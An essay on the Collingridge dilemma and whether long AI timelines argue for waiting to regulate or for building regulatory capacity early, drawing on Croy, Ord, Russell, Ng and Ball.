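# The Collingridge dilemma and whether distant AI risks justify early regulation

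## The Collingridge dilemma and the argument from long timelines

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to regulate a new technology. Early in a technology's life, governments could change its course easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology at Aston University, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the "dilemma of control". Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later authors cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

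Writers on artificial intelligence usually raise the dilemma as a question of timing, as does *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI. If the gravest dangers of AI are decades away, regulation might be premature, because ignorance is at its greatest now. Or the distance might give governments time to prepare cheaply and in small steps. One can ask what would follow if the dangers were that distant without believing that they are.

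### Knowledge early, control late

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the two conditions Collingridge started from. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to prevent them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant control. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". A government may well suspect a harm at the early stage, but it doesn't know enough to justify acting on the suspicion.

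In the Collingridge dilemma, an established technology is hard to control because of entrenchment, the build-up of investment, dependence and interests around it. Entrenchment is partly technical, since other technologies come to rely on the first one and would have to change with it. The legal scholar Edward Parson describes a political part in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, where constituencies form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply.

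His standard illustration was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the social changes that cars would bring. These effects are now well known but very hard to change. Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, adds that transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

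In 1906, a Royal Commission in Britain studied the risks of motor cars and, according to Chesterman, put dust first. Fatal accidents were already a grievance, and that October a member of Parliament asked whether the government would legislate to make the roads safe again, according to Hansard (1906), the official record of Parliament. In July 1908, members wanted the government to refuse registration to cars capable of more than twenty miles an hour and to advise local authorities to tar all the roads (Hansard, 1908). The minister, John Burns, replied that he had received 69 applications from local authorities for lower speed limits, including one for two miles an hour, and had granted most of them. Nobody in the 1908 exchange mentioned exhaust fumes.

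Britain did regulate the early car, targeting the harms people could see, so the example differs a little from the usual telling. Accidents and dust were obvious from the start. Partial ignorance did not stop governments from acting, but it led them to act on the wrong problems, or at least on ones that later turned out to be a small part of the whole. Parson makes the related point that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control is impossible, but that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread.

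### The pacing problem

Many authors mention the dilemma together with a different difficulty, the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that as a result, obsolete rules govern some problems and other problems escape meaningful oversight. Part of the slowness comes from procedure. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how American agencies must take each new rule through layers of analysis and review, while their lawyers draft it with future lawsuits in mind.

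Either difficulty can occur without the other. A legislature that could pass a well-drafted law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it would still have known nothing about smog from cars, and today it would still face a country built around the car. A government may also understand a harm well and still be delayed ten years by procedure.

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma make each other worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma, which seems right, because slow lawmaking uses up part of the period in which change is still easy. The dilemma also makes it harder for law to keep pace, because a technology's effects are difficult to predict early in its development. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) points out that, for law to keep pace, somebody usually has to anticipate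 those effects before they become hard to alter.

When a danger is decades away, the extra time directly helps if the obstacle to regulation is slow lawmaking, but it helps with ignorance only to the extent that people learn something useful before the technology becomes entrenched.

### Transformative AI, timelines, lead time and warning time

The distant event in these debates is usually "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, then writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under one of his more concrete tests, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The definition does not depend on whether the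 system is conscious. Muehlhauser says in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers tend to underestimate the size of the change intended. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or of the two world wars.

"Long timelines" is the view that transformative AI is probably decades away, but the phrase has come to cover shorter periods. In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, Helen Toner (2025) recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected very advanced AI in ten or twenty years, and their opponents answered that there was no evidence it would arrive in the next thirty or so. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *Broad Timelines* that many people now described as having long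 timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. The argument for waiting depends mostly on the older, longer sense.

A person can think transformative AI will probably not arrive soon and still want some precautions in case it does. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of its arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, while stressing how uncertain he was.

Whether waiting is safe depends on two further quantities. Lead time is how long it takes to build a working response, counted from the decision to start. Warning time is the time between the first evidence clear enough to act on and the harm itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a harm will arrive in 40 years, a response takes 10 years to build, and clear evidence appears 2 years before the harm. A government that waits for the evidence will start in year 38 and finish in year 48, eight years late. It could, however, wait until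 year 30 and still finish in time.

More generally, let T be the time until the harm, L the lead time and W the warning time. Waiting for clear evidence works only if W is at least as large as L. That condition doesn't depend on T, which affects only the latest safe starting date, T − L. A long timeline therefore gives a government time to wait, but the government can use that time with confidence only if it has a fair idea of T. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. He expects the uncertainty to last until events are already happening, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible.

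### What "early regulation" can mean

Chesterman writes that for emerging technologies the real question is "not whether to regulate, but when". The answer may depend on the measure, and people use "early regulation" to mean at least three different ones.

A substantive rule requires or forbids certain ways of building or using AI. An extreme case would be a ban on research into general AI, which Chesterman compares to the restrictions on biological and chemical weapons; he notes that no major jurisdiction has supported one. The main risk with early substantive rules is misspecification, where lawmakers aim a rule at the wrong target or write it in terms that no longer fit the technology. Dickinson's example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress wrote it in 1986 against hackers who broke into government computers, and in 1996 extended it to practically any machine connected to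 the internet. Once office computers were common, the statute arguably covered an employee who checked private email at work. The Supreme Court did not settle on a narrower reading until 2021.

Regulatory capacity is the staff, information, testing ability and legal authority that a government needs to regulate well. Parson lists similar requirements for control but adds the ability to build political support, which no statute can create. The British AI Safety Institute, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) calls the world's first, is an example of regulatory capacity. Requiring companies to report their safety tests is a borderline case, because it informs the regulator without dictating product design, but companies still have to pay for it.

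Conditional rules are laws that a legislature passes now but that take effect only when a stated trigger is met. A statute might, for instance, require a licence to train new models once some model has passed a specified test of doing scientific research without human help. Lawmakers would then have done the slow procedural work in advance, and if no model ever passed the test, the licensing duty would cost companies nothing. But lawmakers must choose the trigger early, under the same ignorance that makes ordinary rules risky. Conditional rules also require some regulatory capacity to judge when a model has met the trigger, and without it they are probably of little use.

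### Two arguments from the same premise

The argument for waiting runs as follows.

1. The gravest dangers of AI are decades away.
2. Nobody can yet know what the systems behind those dangers will look like, so rules written today will probably be misspecified.
3. Misspecified rules do lasting damage, because legislatures seldom repeal them and companies build around them.
4. Clear evidence of the dangers will arrive early enough for governments to respond to it then.
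5. Therefore regulation now is premature.

The argument for early capacity starts in the same place.

1. The gravest dangers of AI are decades away.
2. Governments need years to build a working response, and clear evidence may leave them less time than that.
3. Skilled staff, good tests and powers to obtain information will be useful across many of the forms the dangers could take.
4. Building these things now is cheap, and governments can correct the mistakes they make along the way.
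5. The work will become harder as AI becomes entrenched.
6. Therefore governments should use the time to build capacity now.

Neither the Collingridge dilemma nor the argument from long timelines applies to every harm from AI. The people with long timelines in Toner's account wanted attention to go to bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Someone could favour strict rules on all of these while thinking it far too soon to regulate for transformative AI.

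The two conclusions are also compatible if "regulation" in the first means substantive rules. A government could decline to write such rules for transformative AI and still hire people who know how to test models. Dickinson, whose case against AI statutes does not rest on long timelines, objects mainly to rules specific to one technology. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which concerns the possibility of conscious AI, uses Collingridge to argue for building governance infrastructure before there is proof. The conclusions conflict when someone argues that governments should do nothing yet because the danger is distant, or that they should start writing rules because preparation is valuable.

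The most direct disagreement is over whether warning signs would appear early enough for governments to build competent regulators before serious harm occurs. The argument for waiting assumes they would. If they would not, present ignorance about the risks would be no reason to wait. Relevant evidence would include how long governments have taken to build such regulators, and how long before the worst effects of earlier technologies the warning signs appeared.

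A second disagreement is over how much harm regulatory mistakes do. If bad rules are common and hard to remove, the case for holding back on them is strong, and the record of past regulation can help show whether they are. The same question applies to building regulatory capacity, which may do harm that does not show up in a budget. Dickinson warns that regulators who gather technical knowledge risk capture, in which the industry comes to steer the body that oversees it. An agency that begins by studying AI might also acquire powers that nobody intended. How often that happens affects whether building capacity is a low-risk option that can be corrected later.

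Control may not get harder over time. Economic dependence on AI, which one can try to measure, will presumably grow, but political willingness to regulate could grow too. Ord suggests that by 2035 unemployment from AI might be high and public feeling about it very strong, in which case legislators could pass measures that they can't pass today.

Finally, government capacity can go out of date too. Ord points out that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, did not exist nine years before he wrote. A testing team assembled then would have had to relearn much of its work, though its legal powers and its habits of working with companies might have carried over. It is uncertain how much of what a government builds now would survive another change of that size, and this matters more when the timeline is longer.

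## What Collingridge proposed and what his critics say

Collingridge wanted more control over technology, but he thought nobody could predict the harms of a new technology well enough to write sensible rules against them in advance. He didn't expect better forecasting to change this, so his remedy relied on decisions that are easy to correct. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, encourages the mistaken reading that the dilemma is advice to regulate early. He writes that regulation can succeed while a technology is young and unpopular, and that Collingridge mostly urged people to exert more control.

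*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable, and presents him as an advocate of governance that adapts to new evidence. It also calls the governance he wanted proactive, which is accurate only if "proactive" means preparing to correct mistakes, since he had little hope of anticipating them.

### Decisions under ignorance

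Decision theorists distinguish risk from ignorance. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes of each option and give each outcome a probability. They can then multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total. An insurer setting a premium for car theft is roughly in this position. Under ignorance, the list of outcomes is incomplete. Nobody in 1908 could have given a sensible probability to lead pollution from petrol, because nobody had thought of it.

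Collingridge treated early choices about technology as decisions under ignorance. According to Croy, he therefore thought Bayesian decision theory, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities, could not make prediction workable. A Bayesian can respond by adding an entry for "something nobody has thought of" and giving it a probability of, say, 30%. But the calculation also needs a figure for how good or bad that unknown thing would be, and there is little to base one on. Genus and Stirling agree with Collingridge and regard such calculations as deeply misleading. This seems too strong for AI timelines, where even a rough probability is informative. A government that sees a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years has a reason to do some of its preparation before year thirty.

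Collingridge based this view on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory and make progress by looking for its errors. He extended the idea to decisions, opposing what he called the justificationist view that a decision is rational only if the people making it can fully justify it. He thought that nobody can do this, and that rational decision-makers therefore look for their mistakes and stay able to fix them.

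Collingridge also drew on the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. The administrator could try to rank every relevant value, list every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices, and work out which policy served the values best. Or he could aim to keep prices level, keep a few other goals such as full employment in mind, and ignore the rest. Lindblom thought real administrators do something like the latter, building on existing policies and adjusting them in small steps, an approach known as incrementalism. He approved of this, as Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains, because it is quicker than the comprehensive method and still responds to a broad range of people. In his account, the groups that a policy affects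 keep bargaining and adjusting to one another, which helps to prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge added that people should avoid any decision that can't proceed in small steps.

According to Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015), Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. His positive strategy has attracted less interest. *Incrementalism* calls it "a spent intellectual force" and quotes a 1993 complaint, co-written by Collingridge, that it had never produced a lively research tradition. This loss of interest doesn't refute the strategy, and people still recommend trial and error to regulators. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) compares it to the way scientists test hypotheses and keep or reject them.

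A more serious difficulty is that trial and error works only if people notice an error in time and survive it. Genus and Stirling acknowledge a version of this problem, since climate change seems to require urgent change on a scale that small steps may not achieve. They reply that small steps can add up to radical change, but accept that the tension remains. With the gravest AI risks, the problem is that governments might not get a second attempt after a catastrophe, although they can still learn by trial and error about their own rules or today's AI systems.

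### How to tell whether a decision is correctable

Collingridge's word for ease of correction was "corrigibility". (AI safety researchers use the same word for something else, an AI system that accepts correction.) In the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is corrigible if people can find out soon and at little expense that it was wrong, and if the error does little damage before somebody removes it. Four quantities matter:

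- Monitoring cost is what people spend on finding out whether the decision was mistaken.
- Error cost is the loss they suffer while the mistake stands.
- Control cost is the cost of applying the remedy.
- Response time is how long they take to discover the mistake and put it right.

A mistake costs roughly (M + E) × R + C, where M is the monitoring cost per year, E the error cost per year, R the response time in years and C the control cost. Halving the response time can therefore save more than making the remedy much cheaper.

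For cases where nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them. He also valued insensitivity to error, meaning that choosing the wrong option is only slightly worse than choosing the right one. He regarded making corrigible decisions, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open as the same policy, which he admitted is usually expensive.

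### Why correction fails

Entrenchment is the best-known obstacle to control, but Collingridge described several others, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected.

Firms or countries competing over a technology may focus only on how far and fast they can push it in one direction, and stop looking at alternatives. One example would be an AI race in which every company trains larger versions of the same kind of model.

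Expert dogmatism makes mistakes harder to find. Experts who work for the organisations behind a technology tend to be too optimistic about it, and official secrecy or unequal funding can protect their claims from criticism. A single authority can also dominate a field. Genus and Stirling mention the scientist Kehoe, whose work in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with their acting as advocates, so long as others could challenge them.

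The hedging circle is a self-confirming forecast. Energy planners, for example, assume demand will grow quickly because they fear a shortage more than a surplus. They build large power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so the forecast appears correct and the planners build again. Throughout, expanding the existing system looks safer than investing in efficiency or in smaller, more varied sources.

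Scale also makes a technology harder to change. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap to run per unit of output once they work, but they are very expensive to change if the original decision was wrong.

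The hedging circle should also worry supporters of early AI regulation, because they too argue for acting "just in case". If a government sets up a large AI agency based on a generous forecast of danger, the agency will probably find things to investigate, and its caseload may then seem to confirm the forecast. A small agency carries less of this risk, but someone outside it should still check whether its work was worth doing.

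### A licensing law and a testing office

People may later want to correct a regulation, so Collingridge's test applies to it as much as to the technology. A government could, for example, pass a statute that forbids companies to train large AI models without a licence, or it could set up an office of a few dozen people who test models and publish what they find but cannot block a release. The table compares these two options, assuming that the danger turns out to be small and the government wants to undo what it did.

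| Measure | Licensing statute | Small testing office |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring cost | High, because someone must estimate which useful models companies never built | Low, because an auditor can examine its accounts and reports |
| Error cost | Fees, delays and lost products across the industry | The office's budget, and the time companies spend on its tests |
| Control cost | New legislation, and a settlement for companies that hold licences | Redundancy pay and new posts for the staff |
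| Response time | Probably several years | Probably one or two annual budgets |

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose the statute costs $10 million a year to monitor and $200 million a year in unnecessary burdens, lasts six years before repeal, and costs $100 million to unwind. Under the formula, the mistake costs $1.36 billion. If the office costs $1 million a year to audit and $20 million a year to run, and the government closes it after two years at a cost of $5 million, the mistake costs $47 million. Other figures would change the ratio, but it is hard to find plausible ones that make the office more expensive to reverse than the statute.

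The statute is harder to reverse partly because it would become entrenched. Companies that had paid for licences would have a reason to defend a rule that kept out new competitors, and lawyers and compliance staff would build careers on it. Other laws and contracts might begin to refer to the licence. An expiry date would help, since the statute would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and recommends treating AI rules as provisional and giving institutions the authority to adapt them. This shortens the response time, but it has a drawback that Collingridge's measures don't capture. Legislators sometimes want a safety rule to be hard to undo, so that companies can't get it repealed by lobbying in a bad year.

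The comparison looks different if the danger is real. Suppose a licence would have prevented a harm of $5 billion a year, and the legislature needs three years to pass a licensing law after the harm begins. Relying on the office alone would cost $15 billion, even though that option is cheap to reverse. With long timelines, the harm would start much later, and legislators might pass the law before it did, but only if the office or somebody else gave them enough warning.

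It also matters whether anybody would act on the warning. According to *Who Can Change Course?*, a 2026 review of AI sovereignty, an institution that wants to turn a well-supported complaint into a change of practice needs a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and practical power to carry it out. An advisory panel can raise awareness and still fail this test if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. A testing office could fail in the same way. The government could easily close it, but it might do nothing to make AI easier to correct. Legally requiring a minister to reply to the office's findings would be a modest remedy and fairly easy to reverse.

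A small early effort is also limited by its size. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers need the resources to act early and to scale up. A few dozen testers could not supervise an industry, so starting small makes sense only if the effort can grow quickly.

### Croy's objection about cost

Collingridge called his problem a dilemma but never set it out as a formal argument. Croy did so, and one of his versions runs roughly as follows.

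1. Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or they try to control it by reacting to the consequences as they appear.
2. If they rely on early prediction, they fail, because the predictions are unreliable.
3. If they rely on reacting, they fail, because the technology has become too rigid to change.
4. Therefore they fail, either through unreliable prediction or through rigidity.

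The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Bayesians deny that early prediction always fails. Collingridge accepted that it does, and tried instead to show that technologies need not become hard to change if people develop them through decisions that can be corrected later.

Croy mainly objects that this solution still requires prediction. Flexibility costs money, and a developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on finding and fixing errors, which depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge thought flexibility was most valuable in the early period, but that is also when people know least about what it is worth.

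Croy similarly argues that it makes no sense to maximise the number of open options, because every decision closes some and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite. People want to keep the good options, and they need some foresight to tell which those are. He adds that speed can matter more than flexibility, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS.

Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its environment. Croy replies that people develop technology to get benefits that exceed the costs, and those benefits and costs also depend on the environment.

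Collingridge and his critics seem to be right about different questions. His method can rank a testing office and a licensing regime by how easy they are to reverse. The office is easier to close than the regime is to repeal, and we can know this without forecasting AI because people have long observed how legislatures, agencies and budgets work. But the method can't determine whether the office should cost $5 million a year or $500 million, or whether the government should pay for it at all. Those answers depend on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how much the office would reduce it, all of which must be estimated even if the policy is flexible. Formal models of option value are attempts to quantify the same trade-off.

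### Knowledge by degrees

Croy's own solution is to reject the choice between early ignorance and late knowledge, a move logicians call slipping between the horns. He thinks most technologies fall between the two, because people learn to predict their effects gradually. An electric car in 1990 was new in some ways, but people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908.

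Croy argues that the right strategy depends on how much people know. If they know nothing, they might as well choose at random, since they have no reason to prefer a flexible path. If they know a little, it makes sense to try a variety of approaches and ensure that some are corrigible. As predictions improve, the case for particular approaches gets stronger and variety matters less. If people can foresee a serious danger, it can justify slower development and more spending on correction. Croy thus gives up the claim that every technology should be corrigible and asks only that some of the alternatives are corrigible.

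Knowledge about AI is incomplete, but researchers can test existing systems and watch how their abilities change, so governments are not so ignorant that every policy is as good as any other. This supports most of the case for building inexpensive capacity early. A testing office is a reasonable choice as one of several approaches. It also produces some of the knowledge that later choices depend on, which a licensing statute would do only indirectly.

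Croy's argument gives less guidance on how large the office should be or how long to wait before moving beyond it. It supports starting small and spending more as predictions prove reliable. It also supports trying different approaches, so a government that built a testing office and refused to try anything else would be following only part of Croy's advice. Some experiments with substantive rules, limited in scope and duration, would also fit that advice. Knowledge of current systems may be of little help in understanding the ones that eventually cause the gravest harm. If those are forty years away and work on different principles, governments today may be closer to 1908 than to 1990, and the case for anything beyond a modest office is weaker.

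### Time, knowledge and power

Other critics question how Collingridge framed the problem. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, concerning time, knowledge and power.

The dilemma is based on the assumption that a technology moves from an early stage to a late one, more or less in a line from research to market. Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which makes the dilemma awkward to apply to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* reports the view that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, which suggests a late stage. Transformative AI is still at an early stage if timelines are long. The two can be treated as separate technologies, but if transformative systems develop out of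 generative ones, the entrenchment may carry over while knowledge of the risks does not.

The dilemma assumes that people need facts about a technology's future consequences before they can control it. Liebert and Schmidt answer that much modern research is "technoscience", in which practical purposes shape even basic work from the start. Assessors can therefore discuss a project's purposes and potential early, without forecasting its effects. This helps somewhat with AI, since several companies openly aim to build systems that match or exceed human abilities, and the public can debate now whether it wants them. But a legislator cannot work out what a licence should require from a developer's purpose alone.

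The dilemma assumes that the power to control a technology lies with someone outside it, usually a government. Liebert and Schmidt would include researchers and other participants who can shape a project from within. An AI developer can change a model before release much faster than a government agency can, but it may have strong commercial reasons not to, so outside control still seems necessary as a check.

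They also worry that people who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might develop no new technologies at all, because almost any important technology becomes hard to reverse once enough people depend on it. Liebert and Schmidt prefer to manage the dilemma without expecting to eliminate it. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, objects even to treating it as a problem to be solved, because this turns the future into an object of technical design. His objection has some force against anyone who promises to secure a future decades away through regulation, but less against a government that takes small steps and expects to be wrong about some of them.

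### Who gets a say

Genus and Stirling argue that the literature on responsible innovation neglects much of Collingridge's work. Some authors mention corrigibility, but few discuss the hedging circle, dogmatism or the problems of scale. The omission matters because the dilemma alone doesn't favour any particular policy. One author can cite it to argue for acting before it is too late, and another to argue for waiting until more is known. If they also accept Collingridge's remedy, both have to show that their proposal would be easy to correct.

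Critics also say Collingridge's remedy is incomplete. He wanted technological decisions to come out of bargaining among groups that share power, each with a veto. But he did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, bring them into the process or give them influence over much stronger interests. These questions are harder when the effects are decades away, since many of the people concerned are children or not yet born.

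Giving every group a veto would also work against Collingridge's own measures. The more people who must agree to a correction, the longer it takes, and an industry that benefits from a mistake could block its removal. A small circle of officials and company scientists might act quickly, though, but miss the mistake. People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. A company might call a licensing rule an error because it delayed a product by a year, while people worried about the product might think the delay was the rule's purpose. The staff of a testing office would face the same problem on a smaller scale when they chose which harms to test for.

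## Arguments over whether a distant risk can wait

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*). He said people might settle and crowd the planet hundreds of years from now. In a longer extract in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), he added that the wait might be thousands of years and that he thought it unproductive to work on such a problem yet. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. According to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he also said he did not object to committees studying the question, as long as he did not have to sit on one.

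Ng was explaining how he spent his own time, and he was thinking of a risk centuries away. His Mars comparison also conflates three claims: that the danger is far off, that it may never come, and that nobody can do useful work on it today. He stressed the second when he wrote that we haven't even landed on Mars.

### Russell's asteroid

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed.

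Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a project to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

This argument works well against the first two of Ng's claims but hardly at all against the third. Engineers trying to deflect an asteroid can measure its mass and path, and they know what success would look like. Someone writing safety rules in 2019 for the AI of 2069 would have had nothing comparable to measure. If early work is useless, a long lead time is worrying but doesn't justify starting early.

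The reply is also consistent with starting late. If governments knew both the date and the lead time, they could put off the work for years and would probably have better rockets by then. Russell argues for starting immediately because the lead time is unknown, but the easiest response is to find out the lead time, which is a much smaller job than building the rocket. With AI, the date is uncertain as well. A cautious government would subtract the longest plausible lead time from the earliest plausible date, and might well find that it should already have started.

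### Which work is better done early

Ord had looked more closely at the timing question in a 2014 essay about work to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or its future permanently ruined. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, which is almost exactly the long timeline at issue here. He based this on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the group.

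The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved this part anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

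Four considerations favour starting early.

- Course setting is working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction. The sooner people correct a wrong course, the less they waste.
- Self-improvement covers training, better organisation and political influence. Ord counts only lasting gains that need little upkeep.
- Growth means using effort now to get more effort later, for example by raising money or recruiting people. He thought an early hour of recruiting could yield a hundred hours of work.
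- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this one, since the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

He guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. In a later note, he credited a colleague with a further argument for doing some specific research early, as a hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected. In that case, few people will have worked on it, so each extra piece of work counts for more.

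Ord was not writing about governments, and some of his conclusions change when applied to them. His point about nearsightedness still applies, since a detailed safety rule for the AI systems of 2055 is very specific work. Serial depth, the need to do some steps in order, probably matters more for a regulator than for a researcher. However much it spends, a government cannot do all the steps at once, because a legislature has to pass a statute before an agency can write rules under it, and the agency has to hire people before it can test anything.

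Self-improvement applies less well to regulation. A legal power to demand information fits Ord's definition because it needs little upkeep, but a testing team does not, because its skills soon go out of date. Growth is also hard to apply. A charity that recruits more supporters clearly succeeds by Ord's measure, but an agency that keeps recruiting may only be serving its own interests.

Course setting gives a government reasons both to act early and to wait. Lawmakers must choose early on whether to regulate AI models or the companies that make them, and a wrong choice is hard to change. But Ord recommends finding the better course before switching to it. A government that commits to an approach in order to start early does so without knowing whether it is the right one, which is what advocates of waiting fear most.

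### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90% in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025. But he opposes ambitious regulation now because he thinks it can create "path dependency", where early rules shape what companies build and how markets develop, and later governments have to work with the result.

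Ball's example is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He worries about a future in which a single AI company is worth $50 trillion, and thinks widely available models might prevent such a concentration of power. Strict early rules could eliminate open models and help produce the concentration he fears. He also admits that open models might be terrible. Nobody knows yet whether AI companies will resemble utilities or Standard Oil, and he thinks ambitious rules should wait until that is known.

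On this view, a government that acts too soon could make several mistakes at once, each making the others harder to correct. It might legislate against rogue AI when the real problem was concentrated power. It might set a threshold for the computing power used in training when it should have regulated companies, or give the job of regulating to a body that the industry later captures.

These arguments are persuasive against large, rigid rules. But technologies also become entrenched when governments hold back, and a company worth $50 trillion would be very hard to regulate for the first time. Ball's own fear is therefore a reason to give governments some power over such a company before one exists.

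He is also willing to revise his view as he learns. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. A year later he supported its successor, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies. Between the two bills, he was impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He accepts small measures now, and he thinks government is well placed to deal with very unlikely catastrophes, which markets and insurance handle badly. His work in government included the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

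Adam Thierer goes further. His "permissionless innovation", as Winter and Bullock (2026) describe it in *Radical Optionality*, would limit government to enforcing existing law and helping industry agree on voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, have some sympathy with this. They think the hands-off American approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than the 1992 attempt to regulate home taping, which the personal computer soon made irrelevant.

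They reply that Thierer's view depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. One can believe that governments overregulated nuclear power stations without wanting private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to somebody who expects transformative AI soon. It is weaker if the technology is decades away, because Thierer could agree that such a technology will need laws but say that it doesn't exist yet. He would still have to explain how existing law copes with a disaster too large for any company to pay for, since the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it owns.

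Another objection is that speculation about the future is a poor basis for policy. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who dislikes treating the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to be solved, made this complaint about writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. Writers would begin by saying that if engineers could one day do some remarkable thing, society would face a grave question. They would soon drop the "if" and treat the question as though it needed an immediate answer. Nordmann thought this took ethical attention away from existing technologies, which needed it more.

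Nordmann is right that the "if" often disappears, but the remedy may be to state how likely the event is and base the size of the response on that. His objection is stronger when nobody can give even a rough probability.

A chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026) that premature rules can prolong the ignorance that prompted them. If a government restricts a technology because nobody understands its risks, the restriction can prevent the experiments that would have explained them, so both the uncertainty and the restriction remain. Engineers may also design their systems around a rule, making its technical effects harder to undo than the rule itself. And a government that has passed an impressive law may feel it has dealt with the matter and neglect less dramatic harms already happening.

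The same essay proposes substantial powers for government. The author wants an observatory with access to company data, reports of incidents and near misses, and enough expertise to interpret them. It would have a direct route to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Legislators would have to grant these powers in advance, because quick intervention is impossible if the statute takes three years to pass. The author differs from many advocates of early regulation mostly in wanting the powers used only on evidence.

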